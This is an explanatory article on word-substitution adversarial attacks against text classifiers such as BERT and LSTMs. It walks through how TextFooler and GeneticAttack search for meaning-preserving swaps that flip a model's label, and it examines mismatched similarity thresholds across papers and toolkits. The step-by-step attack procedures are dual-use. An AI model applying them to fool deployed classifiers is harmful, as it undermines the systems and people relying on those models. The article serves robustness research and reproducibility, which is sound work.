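# Inconsistent attack settings and reproducibility in research on adversarial text

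## How word-substitution attacks work and which settings they depend on

Adversarial text is writing that someone has altered, often by only a word or two, so that a computer model gives a wrong answer about it while a human reader would answer as before. Most of the research concerns text classifiers, which are models that assign a passage one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news story. From about 2018, researchers published many methods for attacking these models, each with a figure for how often the method changed the model's answer. These figures are hard to compare because research groups differed in how far they let the altered text stray from the original, how many times they ran the model on each passage, and which inputs they used to calculate the percentage. A higher figure could come from any of these differences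 just as easily as from a better attack.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a movie-review classifier that correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but labels it positive when "film" is changed to "films". (The caption describes the flip as positive to negative, but the labels printed beside the two sentences and the plain sense of the review put negative first.) A human reader would still see the review as negative. The altered sentence is called an adversarial example, and the model it fools is called the victim model.

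A classifier of this kind computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one. Score-based attacks use these probabilities to find useful changes. If a new wording lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70, the label stays the same, but the attacker learns that the change went in a useful direction. TextFooler and GeneticAttack, the running examples from here on, are both score-based. They are also black-box, meaning the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings or training data and can only feed it texts and read the resulting labels and probabilities. Each text fed to the model is one query.

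### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a software toolkit that builds every attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is a survey of the field organized around the same four parts.

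The goal function tests whether the model's output counts as a successful attack. An untargeted goal accepts any wrong label, while a targeted goal accepts only one particular wrong label. The two goals are equivalent when there are only two labels, but the untargeted goal is easier to meet when there are three or more.

The transformation is the rule that proposes changes to the text. Word-substitution attacks need a source of substitutes, and researchers have used several. WordNet is an English database that lists synonyms, and HowNet is a knowledge base that describes words by smaller units of meaning. A masked language model fills a blank in the sentence with words likely to fit there. Word embeddings give each word a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar uses lie close together. Ordinary embeddings also place "fast" and "slow" close together, because the two words appear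 in similar sentences. Counter-fitted embeddings correct for this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. Both running examples take their substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings.

Constraints are yes-or-no tests that an altered text must pass to count as valid. Morris and colleagues sort them into four kinds, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, which breaks a semantic constraint. "Shall I compares thee" breaks a grammatical one. "Am I gonna compare thee" roughly keeps the meaning but breaks a third kind, because a reader would suspect that someone had altered the line. The fourth kind limits how many characters may differ. In practice, software checks the constraints, usually by comparing a score with a cutoff. For instance, an attack can use the Universal Sentence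 Encoder (USE) to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, then reject any candidate whose similarity to the original falls below a threshold that the researcher chooses.

The search method is the procedure for looking through the permitted texts for one that meets the goal. Authors usually present this part as their contribution.

### The search space and its size

The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space, meaning all the altered texts that the attack may use. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define it formally. In slightly different notation:

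S(x) = { x′ ∈ R(x) : C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₘ(x, x′) are all true }

Here x is the original text, R(x) is the set of texts that the transformation can make from it, and each C is one constraint. An adversarial example exists if some x′ in S(x) meets the goal function. Whether the attack finds it depends on the search method and on how many queries the attacker can make.

R(x) gets large very quickly. Suppose a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes. Every word can stay as it is or become one of T others, which makes T + 1 options per word, and the options multiply. Leaving out the untouched original, the number of altered texts is

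(T + 1)^W − 1

In the review "dull, lifeless film", an attacker might replace "dull" with "boring" or "tedious", "lifeless" with "flat" or "inert", and "film" with "movie" or "picture". Then T = 2 and W = 3, so there are 3³ − 1 = 26 altered texts. Six of them change one word, twelve change two, and eight change all three. The formula counts texts before any constraint applies. If a constraint rejects every text containing "inert", 17 remain. If instead the attacker may change only one word, 6 remain.

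A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has 51²⁰ − 1 altered versions, roughly 1.4 × 10³⁴. No one can run a classifier that many times, so every practical attack relies on a shortcut.

### A greedy attack, step by step

The most common shortcut is greedy search with word importance ranking, which replaces the most influential word with the best available substitute, then moves on to the next most influential. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which works this way.

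1. Score the words. Run the victim model on the original text, then once more for each word with that word deleted. A word's importance is the drop in the probability of the correct label: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where Y is the correct label and F_Y its probability. If the deletion alone flips the label, add the amount by which the new label's probability rose.
2. Order the words from most to least important, and drop stop words such as "the", whose replacement would wreck the grammar.
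3. Take the top word and fetch up to 50 of its nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings, leaving out any that are not close enough.
4. Discard the candidates that fail a constraint. A candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word, and the sentence that contains it must score above the USE threshold.
5. Run the model on the survivors. If any of them flips the label, keep the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stop.
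6. If none does, keep the candidate that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability, provided that this improves on the current text. Go back to step 3 with the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the Philip Glass sentence a 0.90 probability of being negative. Deleting "skip" lowers this to 0.55, deleting "film" lowers it to 0.70, and the other deletions hardly change it, so the attack starts with "skip" (importance 0.35) and then moves to "film" (0.20). Among the neighbors of "skip", "omission" fails the part-of-speech test and "jump" fails the sentence test. "Omit" lowers the probability to 0.75 and "forgo" lowers it to 0.68. Neither flips the label, so the attack keeps "forgo", which lowers the probability more. Replacing "film" with "films" then lowers the probability to 0.45, which flips the label to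 positive, and the attack stops with "Forgo the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

Greedy search does not revisit its choices, so the swap of "skip" stays in the text even if "films" alone would have been enough, as it was in the real example. But it is fast. The sentence has ten words, three of them stop words, so the attack needs at most 361 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and 7 × 50 for the substitutes. The search space contains about 897 billion texts before constraints.

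Anyone reimplementing the attack will find step 4 ambiguous. Jin and colleagues' prose describes comparing each candidate sentence with the original text, but the threshold test in their pseudocode compares it with the current text, which may already contain several swaps. The pseudocode version is looser, because a series of small changes can each pass the test while the text drifts far from the original.

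### GeneticAttack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and produces better ones from them. The attack, now known as GeneticAttack, starts by making 60 copies of the text, each with one word changed. To make a change, the program picks a word at random, favoring words with many close neighbors, and takes its 8 nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings, minus any that are too far away. It uses a language model to rank these by how well they fit the surrounding words and keeps the top 4. It then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the label the attacker wants.

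If the fittest of the 60 texts gets that label, the attack stops. Otherwise the fittest text survives unchanged, and pairs of parents produce the rest of the next generation, with fitter texts more likely to be chosen as parents. Each child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, and the attack then makes one more change to it. The attack runs for at most 20 generations. Alzantot and colleagues also capped the share of words that the attack could alter, and they counted a run as a failure if it exceeded the cap or ran out of generations. Testing up to 4 candidates for 60 texts over 20 generations takes roughly 4,800 queries, many times what the greedy attack needs on a short sentence.

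One of their examples starts with a review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot", which the victim model labels negative. The altered version has "horrific acting, horrific plot" and a few other swaps, and the model labels it positive.

Side by side, the two attacks differ in all four parts:

| Part | TextFooler | GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
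| Transformation | Up to 50 counter-fitted neighbors per word | Up to 8 counter-fitted neighbors per word |
| Constraints | Word similarity, part of speech, USE sentence similarity | Word distance, language-model fit, cap on share of words changed |
| Search method | Greedy, with word importance ranking | Genetic algorithm |

### Datasets and victim models

The same few English datasets recur throughout this literature. The average lengths below are those that Jin and colleagues give.

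- MR, also known as Rotten Tomatoes: single sentences from movie reviews, positive or negative, about 20 words each.
- IMDB: whole movie reviews with the same two labels, about 215 words each. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* supplies 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing.
- Yelp: customer reviews, about 152 words, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive.
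- AG News: the title and description of a news article, about 43 words together, on world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology.
- SNLI: pairs of sentences, from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The second sentence averages only 8 words, which leaves an attacker little to work with.

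The two models usually attacked are LSTM and BERT. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. BERT is a larger network that its developers trained on a large amount of general text and researchers then tune for a particular task. The version in the TextFooler experiments has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

Papers can use the same model and dataset names for different setups. The LSTM that Alzantot and colleagues attacked on IMDB had 128 units and averaged its outputs over the whole text, and they cut reviews off at 100 words. Jin and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM with 150 units. A table that lists both under "LSTM, IMDB" compares attacks on two different models.

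### Why looser settings give higher numbers

Besides the victim model, papers also differed in their similarity thresholds, source of synonyms, word ranking, query budget (the most times the attacker may run the model on one input) and measure of success. Loosening any of these tends to raise the reported figure, though not all for the same reason.

Thresholds and synonym sources affect the search space. Lowering a threshold keeps every previously valid text and adds new ones, so an exhaustive search succeeds wherever it did before, and perhaps elsewhere too. Greedy search has no such guarantee, because it can make an early swap in the larger space and get stuck, but the effect is usually the same. Yoo and colleagues describe a larger search space as a looser definition of a valid adversarial example. Alzantot and colleagues similarly noted that raising their cap on altered words increases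 success and lowers quality. A source that offers 50 neighbors per word instead of 8 has a similar effect, as does one that fails to exclude antonyms. Replacing "good" with "bad" will flip the label of most reviews, but the model is then right to change its answer.

Word ranking and the query budget don't change the search space, but they affect how much of it the attack explores. Each substitution uses up some of the permitted difference from the original text, so an attack gets further by replacing influential words than by replacing words the model barely uses. Researchers have scored words by deleting them, by masking them, or from the model's gradients, and some of these methods need more queries or more access to the model than others. With a larger query budget, a search keeps the successes it already had and may find more, so a paper that sets no budget gives its attack the most favorable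 setting.

The same attack can have different success rates depending on the denominator. If a model classifies 80 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 60 of those 80, the success rate is 75% if we count only the correctly classified texts and 60% if we count all 100. The goal function, which defines what counts as a successful attack, also varies in strictness. On SNLI, Alzantot and colleagues required entailment to become contradiction or the reverse, whereas Jin and colleagues accepted any change of label.

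New attacks have often changed several of these settings together. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's success rate with GeneticAttack's, but Yoo and colleagues point out that TextFooler filters its candidates with a sentence encoder and GeneticAttack with a language model. A difference between the two rates could come from the search, the filter or both. Running both attacks in the same toolkit does not remove the problem, because a toolkit's packaged version of a published attack, called a recipe, keeps the original constraints. TextAttack now offers 24 such recipes, and its documentation advises users against comparing them directly for this reason.

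## Recovering the settings an attack really used

To write a recipe that keeps a published attack's constraints, a toolkit's developers first have to work out what those constraints were, because the paper and the released code may differ. In the well-documented case of TextFooler, the paper, code and recipe differ on how similar a substitute must be to the original word, how to score the similarity of two sentences, whether a noun may replace a verb, and how to rank words by importance. A result reported "for TextFooler" could therefore come from any of several attacks.

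### The word-similarity threshold

In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues allowed a word to be replaced only by neighbors with a high enough cosine similarity to it, a measure that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their paper sets the minimum at 0.7. TextAttack's developers set it at 0.5 in their recipe for the attack, and they explain in a comment that the released code and some empirical results showed 0.5 to be the real value. TextAttack's own citation lists Di Jin, TextFooler's first author, as a co-author of the toolkit's paper, so a simple misreading of the code seems unlikely.

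A minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 lets a substitute's vector lie up to 45.6 degrees away from the original word's, and a minimum of 0.5 allows 60 degrees. The lower threshold adds substitutes only for words with fewer than 50 neighbors above 0.7, because the attack never takes more than 50. As an invented example, if each of the seven replaceable words in the Philip Glass sentence had 5 neighbors above 0.7 and 15 above 0.5, the attack could make 6⁷ − 1 = 279,935 altered texts under the paper's threshold and 16⁷ − 1 = 268,435,455 under the code's, about 960 times as many.

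The correction also changes how TextFooler compares with GeneticAttack, whose recipe limits the squared distance between two word vectors to 0.5. For vectors of length 1, squared distance and cosine carry the same information:

squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ

so a squared distance of at most 0.5 means a cosine of at least 0.75. (The recipe labels this setting a mean squared error, but it can't be a true mean. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is never more than 4, so an average over eight or more dimensions could never exceed 0.5, and the test would reject nothing.) Next to 0.75, the 0.7 in TextFooler's paper looks like a near match, and a reader could reasonably credit TextFooler's higher success rate to its search method. Next to 0.5, that reading is much weaker. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues use exactly this pair, 0.5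 and 0.75, to illustrate how the two attacks' constraints differ, and they attribute the reported gap in success to TextFooler's leniency. Their footnote calls the figures cosine distances, but they only make sense as similarities, since a larger permitted distance would be the looser setting.

An attack's output can also reveal its similarity threshold. Jin and colleagues shared the altered texts that TextFooler produced, along with the 1,000 test texts per dataset and the trained victim models, according to the copy of their README on Ecosyste.ms. Anyone can pair each altered word with the word it replaced, look up both in the counter-fitted embeddings and compute the cosine. A single pair at 0.6 rules out a threshold of 0.7, and over thousands of swaps the lowest cosine should be just above the real threshold. The README's list of required command-line arguments includes no similarity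 threshold, so reading the README would not have been enough to find the value.

Someone reproducing the published figures should use 0.5, the value the evidence ties to them. Running the attack at 0.7 is legitimate, but it makes the attack stricter, and Jin and colleagues' results don't apply to that version.

### The missing division by pi

TextFooler's second similarity test compares sentences. Jin and colleagues describe the score as the cosine similarity between the USE vectors of the two texts, but do not give the threshold in their method section. A GitHub user noticed that the code instead computed 1 − arccos(c), where c is the cosine and arccos(c) is the angle θ between the vectors. A reply in the thread explained that the line came from the official USE code.

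Angular similarity, the usual score of this type, also subtracts the angle from 1, but divides it by π first:

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

The division keeps the score between 0, for vectors that point in opposite directions, and 1, for vectors that point the same way. Without it, the score is 0 at an angle of one radian (57.3 degrees), −0.57 at a right angle and −2.14 for opposite vectors. Jin and colleagues formally define the similarity function as taking values between 0 and 1, but the code's score can be negative.

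Suppose the code required a score of at least 0.5. The conversion then goes as follows:

1. 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees.
2. The angular similarity is at least 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841.
3. The cosine similarity is at least cos(0.5) = 0.878.

This is why the TextAttack recipe contains the odd-looking threshold 0.840845057, together with a setting that selects the angular metric.

The slip made TextFooler's sentence test stricter than a threshold of 0.5 would be on either standard scale. A cosine threshold of 0.5 allows angles up to 60 degrees, and the same threshold on a proper angular similarity allows angles up to 90 degrees. The word test, by contrast, was looser than the paper claims.

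The arithmetic is exact, but its starting point is a premise. The recipe's comment is conditional ("if the original threshold was" 0.5), and a small change in that value moves the limit a long way. Anyone who finds a different number in the version of the code they have can convert it the same way:

| Minimum of 1 − θ | Largest angle | Angular similarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 rad (28.6°) | 0.841 | 0.878 |
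| 0.7 | 0.3 rad (17.2°) | 0.905 | 0.955 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 rad (11.5°) | 0.936 | 0.980 |

The same uncertainty makes it unclear how far the attack moved the texts in the paper's results. For BERT on AG News, Jin and colleagues report an average semantic similarity of 0.57 between the original and the finished adversarial texts. If they computed this with the code's 1 − θ score, the average corresponds to a cosine of 0.909, and the finished texts are quite close to the originals. If it is an ordinary cosine, as the paper's description implies, the finished texts lie about 55 degrees from the originals, nearly twice the angle that any single step could add.

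A user also asked on GitHub whether the threshold problem that the toolkit's developers reported had been fixed in TextFooler's code, but the thread has no answer. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code was last changed in December 2022.

### The recipe's other settings

For a long text, the recipe's sentence test compares only a 15-word window from each version, made up of the swapped word and the seven words on either side. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, confirm the seven-word setting for TextFooler and find that comparing whole sentences gives even higher similarity scores. One changed word is a larger part of 15 words than of a 215-word film review, so the same threshold is stricter with a window than without one.

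For texts shorter than 15 words, the recipe skips the sentence test. The Philip Glass sentence has ten words, so although "jump" failed the sentence test as a replacement for "skip" in the worked example, the recipe would apply only the word-similarity and part-of-speech tests to it. Reviews in MR average 20 words, so many of them probably skip the sentence test too. On SNLI, the effect depends on which sentences the toolkit counts. The recipe alters only the second sentence of each pair, which averages 8 words. If the toolkit counts only that sentence, almost no SNLI example gets a sentence test, but if it counts both, many do.

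When the test does apply, the recipe compares each new candidate with the current text, as in Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, rather than with the original. The angles between successive versions can at most add up, so if each swap may move the vector by 0.5 radians, two swaps can move it by up to 1 radian, a cosine of 0.54, and three by up to 1.5 radians, a cosine of 0.07. Real attacks should drift much less than this, since successive changes rarely all push in the same direction and the windows for different words cover different stretches of text. But the windows do overlap, and TextFooler changed 22% of the words in AG News texts when it attacked BERT, which is nine or ten words in a 43-word text.

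The recipe's list of stop words comes from TextFooler's public code. In the paper, Jin and colleagues say only that they took their stop words from two language-processing libraries, NLTK and spaCy. The recipe's list includes the expected "the" and "when", but also "not", "never", "nothing", "first", "hundred" and "empty". Protecting "not" is sensible, but protecting "empty" prevents the attack from altering the main complaint in a review that calls a film empty.

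The recipe lets nouns and verbs replace each other, despite the part-of-speech rule in the TextFooler paper. In September 2020, someone asked on TextFooler's GitHub *Issues* page why the original code does this too. The part-of-speech labels may also differ, because Jin and colleagues name spaCy's tagger in the paper and the recipe uses NLTK's.

The paper describes ranking words by deleting each one, but a GitHub user pointed out that the code replaces each word with a placeholder, "<oov>" (for "out of vocabulary"). The user worried that BERT would split the placeholder into four pieces, which could affect how the model reads the other words. The reply was that the placeholder is in the vocabulary and that a test of both methods showed no obvious difference. The recipe follows the paper on ranking, by deleting the word, but follows the code on the word threshold and on nouns and verbs, so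 it matches neither source completely. Even a modest difference in ranking can matter in a greedy search, since each early swap changes the text that later swaps work with.

### The printed recipes on one scale

In their paper on the toolkit, Morris and colleagues print the full settings of each recipe as it stood in 2020. The thresholds can't be compared as printed because some are angular similarities and others are cosines, so the table converts them to cosines and angles. TextBugger mixes misspellings with substitute words. BERT-Attack and BAE take their substitutes from BERT's predictions of which words fit. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, and PSO (particle swarm optimization) searches among substitutes from HowNet.

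| Recipe | Sentence threshold as printed | Equivalent cosine | Largest angle | Texts compared | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | angular 0.841 | 0.878 | 28.6° | 15-word windows, current and new text | Word cosine at least 0.5, part of speech |
| TextBugger | angular 0.8 | 0.809 | 36.0° | Whole texts, original and new | None |
| BERT-Attack | cosine 0.2 | 0.2 | 78.5° | Whole texts, original and new | At most 40% of words changed |
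| BAE | cosine 0.936 | 0.936 | 20.6° | 15-word windows, original and new | Part of speech |
| GeneticAttack | None | – | – | – | Word cosine at least 0.75, language model, at most 20% of words changed |
| PWWS | None | – | – | – | None |
| PSO | None | – | – | – | None |

All seven recipes also refuse to change a stop word or to change the same word twice.

BERT-Attack's threshold of 0.2 barely tests sentence similarity. Chiang and Lee took the AG News texts that TextFooler had attacked, replaced between one and ten of the swapped words with random common words, and scored the results with USE on 15-word windows. The average cosine stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, even though random words rarely keep a sentence's meaning. A cutoff of 0.2 on whole texts, which score higher still, would hardly ever reject anything. TextBugger's 0.809 would not reject much either. Human readers would have to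 judge what threshold is sensible, but the conversion already shows that a recipe can include a sentence constraint that has almost no effect.

PWWS has no similarity test, so the quality of its output depends on WordNet. Chiang and Lee examined its attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, which succeeded on 57.25% of 7,600 test texts. PWWS replaced 26,600 words in the adversarial examples they inspected. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense the original word had in its sentence, and 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "I highly urge it" does not work as a film recommendation. Because PWWS has no similarity test, its 57.25% success rate is hard to compare with the rate for an attack that tests every sentence.

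### The BAE threshold

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) used BERT's predictions to find substitutes that would fit their context better than rule-based synonyms do. The threshold in the toolkit's BAE recipe is 0.936338023, which equals 1 − 0.2/π to all nine decimal places. Converting a minimum of 0.8 on the 1 − θ scale to angular similarity gives the same value, and the developers made that conversion for TextFooler. But the BAE recipe applies the threshold to cosine similarity, where it allows an angle of up to 20.6 degrees. As an angular similarity, it would allow only 11.5 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.980.

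Either the similarity threshold or the metric in TextAttack's BAE recipe is probably wrong, and the recipe alone doesn't show which. TextAttack's source code shows that its USE constraint uses the angular metric by default, so someone either chose cosine for BAE deliberately or copied it from somewhere. The toolkit's summary of its recipes doesn't settle the question, because it lists cosine similarity not only for BAE but also for TextFooler and TextBugger, whose recipes use the angular metric.

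The original threshold could also have been 0.8 on an ordinary cosine scale. That would permit an angle of up to 36.9 degrees and make the toolkit's recipe much stricter than the attack it copies. BAE's released code should settle the question, so it is worth checking before quoting a BAE result from the toolkit. Until then, it is safest to describe what the software does, which is to require a cosine of at least 0.936 over a 15-word window and apply no sentence test to shorter texts.

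### Recipes that change or cover only part of an attack

A recipe keeps its name when its settings change. In 2020, TextAttack's BERT-Attack recipe took up to 48 candidates for each word, as in the original paper. The current documentation gives a default of 8, which the developers chose to keep the running time manageable, and recommends a larger value for staying close to the paper. For a text with ten replaceable words, the change cuts the number of possible altered texts by a factor of about 23 million before constraints are applied. Two papers that used "BERT-Attack in TextAttack", one in 2020 and one with the current default, ran different attacks, and the later attack probably made the victim model look more robust. A report therefore has to give the toolkit's version.

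Other recipes cover only part of the original attack. BAE has four modes: replacing a word, inserting one next to it, doing either, or doing both. The recipe implements only replacement, so its success rate should be compared with the paper's figure for that mode. GeneticAttack's recipe accepts any wrong label, while Alzantot and colleagues required a particular wrong label, so the recipe has an easier task on SNLI. The documentation can also mislead, since its entry for BERT-Attack currently includes a sentence about BAE's replacement mode, apparently copied from the BAE entry.

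Another toolkit may use different settings for the same attack. AI-Testing, an open-source project for testing image, text and audio models, has a "text_fooler" attack whose defaults are 30 candidates per word, a word cosine of 0.5 and a USE threshold of 0.8. Both toolkits use the same value for the disputed word threshold, but AI-Testing takes 20 fewer candidates. The USE threshold of 0.8 sets almost the same limit whether it is a cosine or an angular similarity (equivalent to a cosine of 0.809), but on the 1 − θ scale it would mean a cosine of 0.980.

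### Reported and rerun success rates

Morris and colleagues also reran five of their recipes and compared the results with those in the original papers. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate and, in parentheses, the average percentage of words changed, where the source has one. DeepWordBug is an attack that makes small spelling changes, and SST-2 is another dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

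| Attack | Victim model, dataset | Reported | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0 (14.7) | 73.0 (4.0) |
| BAE | LSTM, MR | 70.2 | 74.4 (12.3) |
| BAE | LSTM, IMDB | 73.2 | 88.8 (2.6) |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3 | 61.5 (15.2) |
| BAE | BERT, IMDB | 45.9 | 55.6 (3.2) |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, AG News | 72.5 | 83.4 (19.4) |
| PSO | LSTM, SST-2 | 93.8 (9.1) | 96.5 (11.5) |
| PSO | LSTM, IMDB | 100.0 (3.7) | 100.0 (1.3) |
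| PSO | BERT, SST-2 | 91.2 (8.2) | 91.3 (12.9) |
| PSO | BERT, IMDB | 98.7 (3.7) | 100.0 (1.2) |
| PSO | BERT, SNLI | 78.9 (11.7) | 91.8 (6.2) |
| TextFooler | LSTM, MR | 96.2 (14.9) | 97.4 (13.6) |
| TextFooler | LSTM, IMDB | 99.7 (5.1) | 100.0 (2.4) |
| TextFooler | LSTM, AG News | 95.8 (18.6) | 95.3 (17.2) |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.7 (16.7) | 88.7 (18.7) |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0 (6.1) | 100.0 (7.2) |
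| TextFooler | BERT, SNLI | 95.5 (18.5) | 96.3 (7.2) |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7 (22.0) | 79.5 (23.5) |

Eight of the 18 reruns were within two points of the original figure, and six differed from it by more than ten. The rerun was higher in 14 cases, lower in three and equal in one. Some of the original figures are calculated from other published results. For example, Jin and colleagues published accuracy before and after the attack, so the success rate for BERT on AG News is (94.2 − 12.5) / 94.2 = 86.7%.

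Morris and colleagues offer three explanations. The first concerns GeneticAttack, whose rerun fell 24 points short. They ran a faster variant instead of the original version, with a stricter language-model check that compares each substitute with the original word rather than the previous altered version. The printed recipes show another reason to expect fewer successes. The original version always keeps the best four candidates for a position, however poor they are, while the faster one limits how far the score may fall and can reject every candidate. The explanation is plausible, but the victim model also changed, since Alzantot and colleagues had attacked their own LSTM on reviews cut to 100 words.

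For BAE, they attribute the difference to word vectors. Garg and Ramakrishnan trained their LSTM models on counter-fitted embeddings, whereas the toolkit's LSTMs use ordinary ones and should be easier to fool with synonyms. This can explain only the two LSTM rows. BERT does not use those embeddings, yet BAE's success rate on BERT rose by 13.2 points on MR and 9.7 on IMDB. The uncertainty about the threshold, discussed above, may explain the rise. If Garg and Ramakrishnan's code required 1 − θ to be at least 0.8, the recipe's cosine setting is looser than the original, which would raise the success rate in all four rows, as happened. This is a guess, and it would be wrong if their threshold was an ordinary cosine of 0.8.

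The third explanation is that the PSO paper uses separate synonym sets for three datasets, while the toolkit merges them into one so that the attack can run on any dataset. More synonyms should make the attack slightly more successful, and the rerun's success rate is equal or slightly higher on SST-2 and IMDB. On SNLI, though, it is 12.9 points higher, a larger increase than this explanation predicts.

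In the SNLI rows, the share of words changed drops from 11.7% to 6.2% for PSO and from 18.5% to 7.2% for TextFooler, even though both attacks succeed at least as often as before. The toolkit may be dividing by the number of words in both sentences of the pair, although the attack can alter only one of them. If so, the attacks are not changing fewer words, and the drop comes only from the larger denominator.

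Nobody explains the remaining large gaps, such as DeepWordBug's rise of 10.9 points or TextFooler's fall of 7.2 points on BERT and AG News. The IMDB rows, including TextFooler's 100% against BERT, are less reliable than the others. Morris and colleagues used only 100 reviews there because some attacks needed more than four days for 1,000, and with so few texts chance alone can shift a rate by several points. On AG News they used 1,000 texts, so chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps.

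The table can't separate the effect of the recipes from the effect of the victim models, because every rerun used the toolkit's own pretrained models and its own random sample of texts. Of the attacks here, only TextFooler clearly allows a cleaner test, because Jin and colleagues shared their models and texts. Someone could run the original code and the recipe on the same BERT model and the same 1,000 AG News texts. Any difference in results would then come from the implementation, and changing one setting at a time, starting with the placeholder in the word ranking, would show which settings were responsible.

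## Setting similarity thresholds by human judgment

A recipe can copy every setting of a published attack and still produce poor adversarial examples, because the original developers may never have checked whether texts that pass their thresholds keep their meaning. The most direct check is to ask people. Morris and colleagues asked readers whether TextFooler's altered texts meant the same as the originals, then raised its thresholds until the readers, on average, agreed that they did. The stricter attack's success rate against BERT was at least 71 percentage points lower on each of five datasets. BERT may therefore be much more robust than earlier papers implied, although a low success rate could also come from a weak search or from thresholds that reject good adversarial examples along with bad ones.

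### What to ask the judges

Morris and colleagues' four types of constraint (semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion) need different checks. A program can measure overlap by counting changed characters. Morris and colleagues also prefer software for checking grammar, because they see grammar as mostly rule-based. Meaning and suspicion need human judges, at least until someone has calibrated an automatic score against human judgments.

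Earlier studies often asked judges how similar two texts were. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers pay people for small online tasks, has a template for this question, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". But people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. "The acting was good" and "the acting was bad" differ in one word out of four, so a judge could reasonably rate them as similar. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They highlighted the differences and required a mean rating of at least 4 (agree).

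For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful adversarial examples. The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler, close to "not sure", and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. The workers often disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

Workers can misread even a clearly worded task. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked workers about single word swaps. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, perhaps because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added a warning with an example and included pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", rejecting workers who got them wrong.

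They then collected ratings from 1 to 7 for 100 swaps from each of four attacks, showing each swap with some of the surrounding text. TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47, PWWS's 2.70, BERT-Attack's 2.55 and BAE's 1.85. BAE scored lowest even though its recipe has the strictest sentence threshold of the four, a cosine of 0.936. BERT proposes words that fit the context, which can include words with the opposite meaning, such as "bad" for "good".

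*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) used pairwise comparisons instead of rating scales. Two linguists saw an original text with two altered versions, from different attacks, and picked the version that better preserved the meaning. This works well for comparing attacks, but it can't set a threshold, because the better of two versions may still distort the meaning.

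### Turning ratings into thresholds

Morris and colleagues set the word threshold first and the sentence threshold second:

1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings, in bins 0.02 wide, and chose a minimum of 0.9 from the average ratings.
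2. With the word threshold fixed at 0.9, they generated adversarial examples at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.
3. Ten workers rated each of 100 examples from every setting, using the question about preserved meaning. At 0.98, the judges on average agreed that the meaning had survived.

Step 3 takes 5,000 ratings, or $300 at the six cents per rating that they paid.

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search with a word threshold of 0.9, a sentence threshold of 0.98 and LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, which rejects any candidate that introduces a grammatical error. A word cosine threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 25.8 degrees between word vectors, compared with 60 degrees at TextFooler's threshold of 0.5. The two sentence thresholds can't be compared in this way, because TFAdjusted measures sentence similarity with a version of BERT tuned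 for that purpose, while TextFooler uses USE. Using 0.98 with USE gives a different filter that isn't based on human ratings.

Morris and colleagues define an alteration as acceptable if its own ratings average at least 4, but they report only the mean over all examples. An attack that averages 4.06 may still produce many examples below 4, so the share of examples that reach 4 would be more useful.

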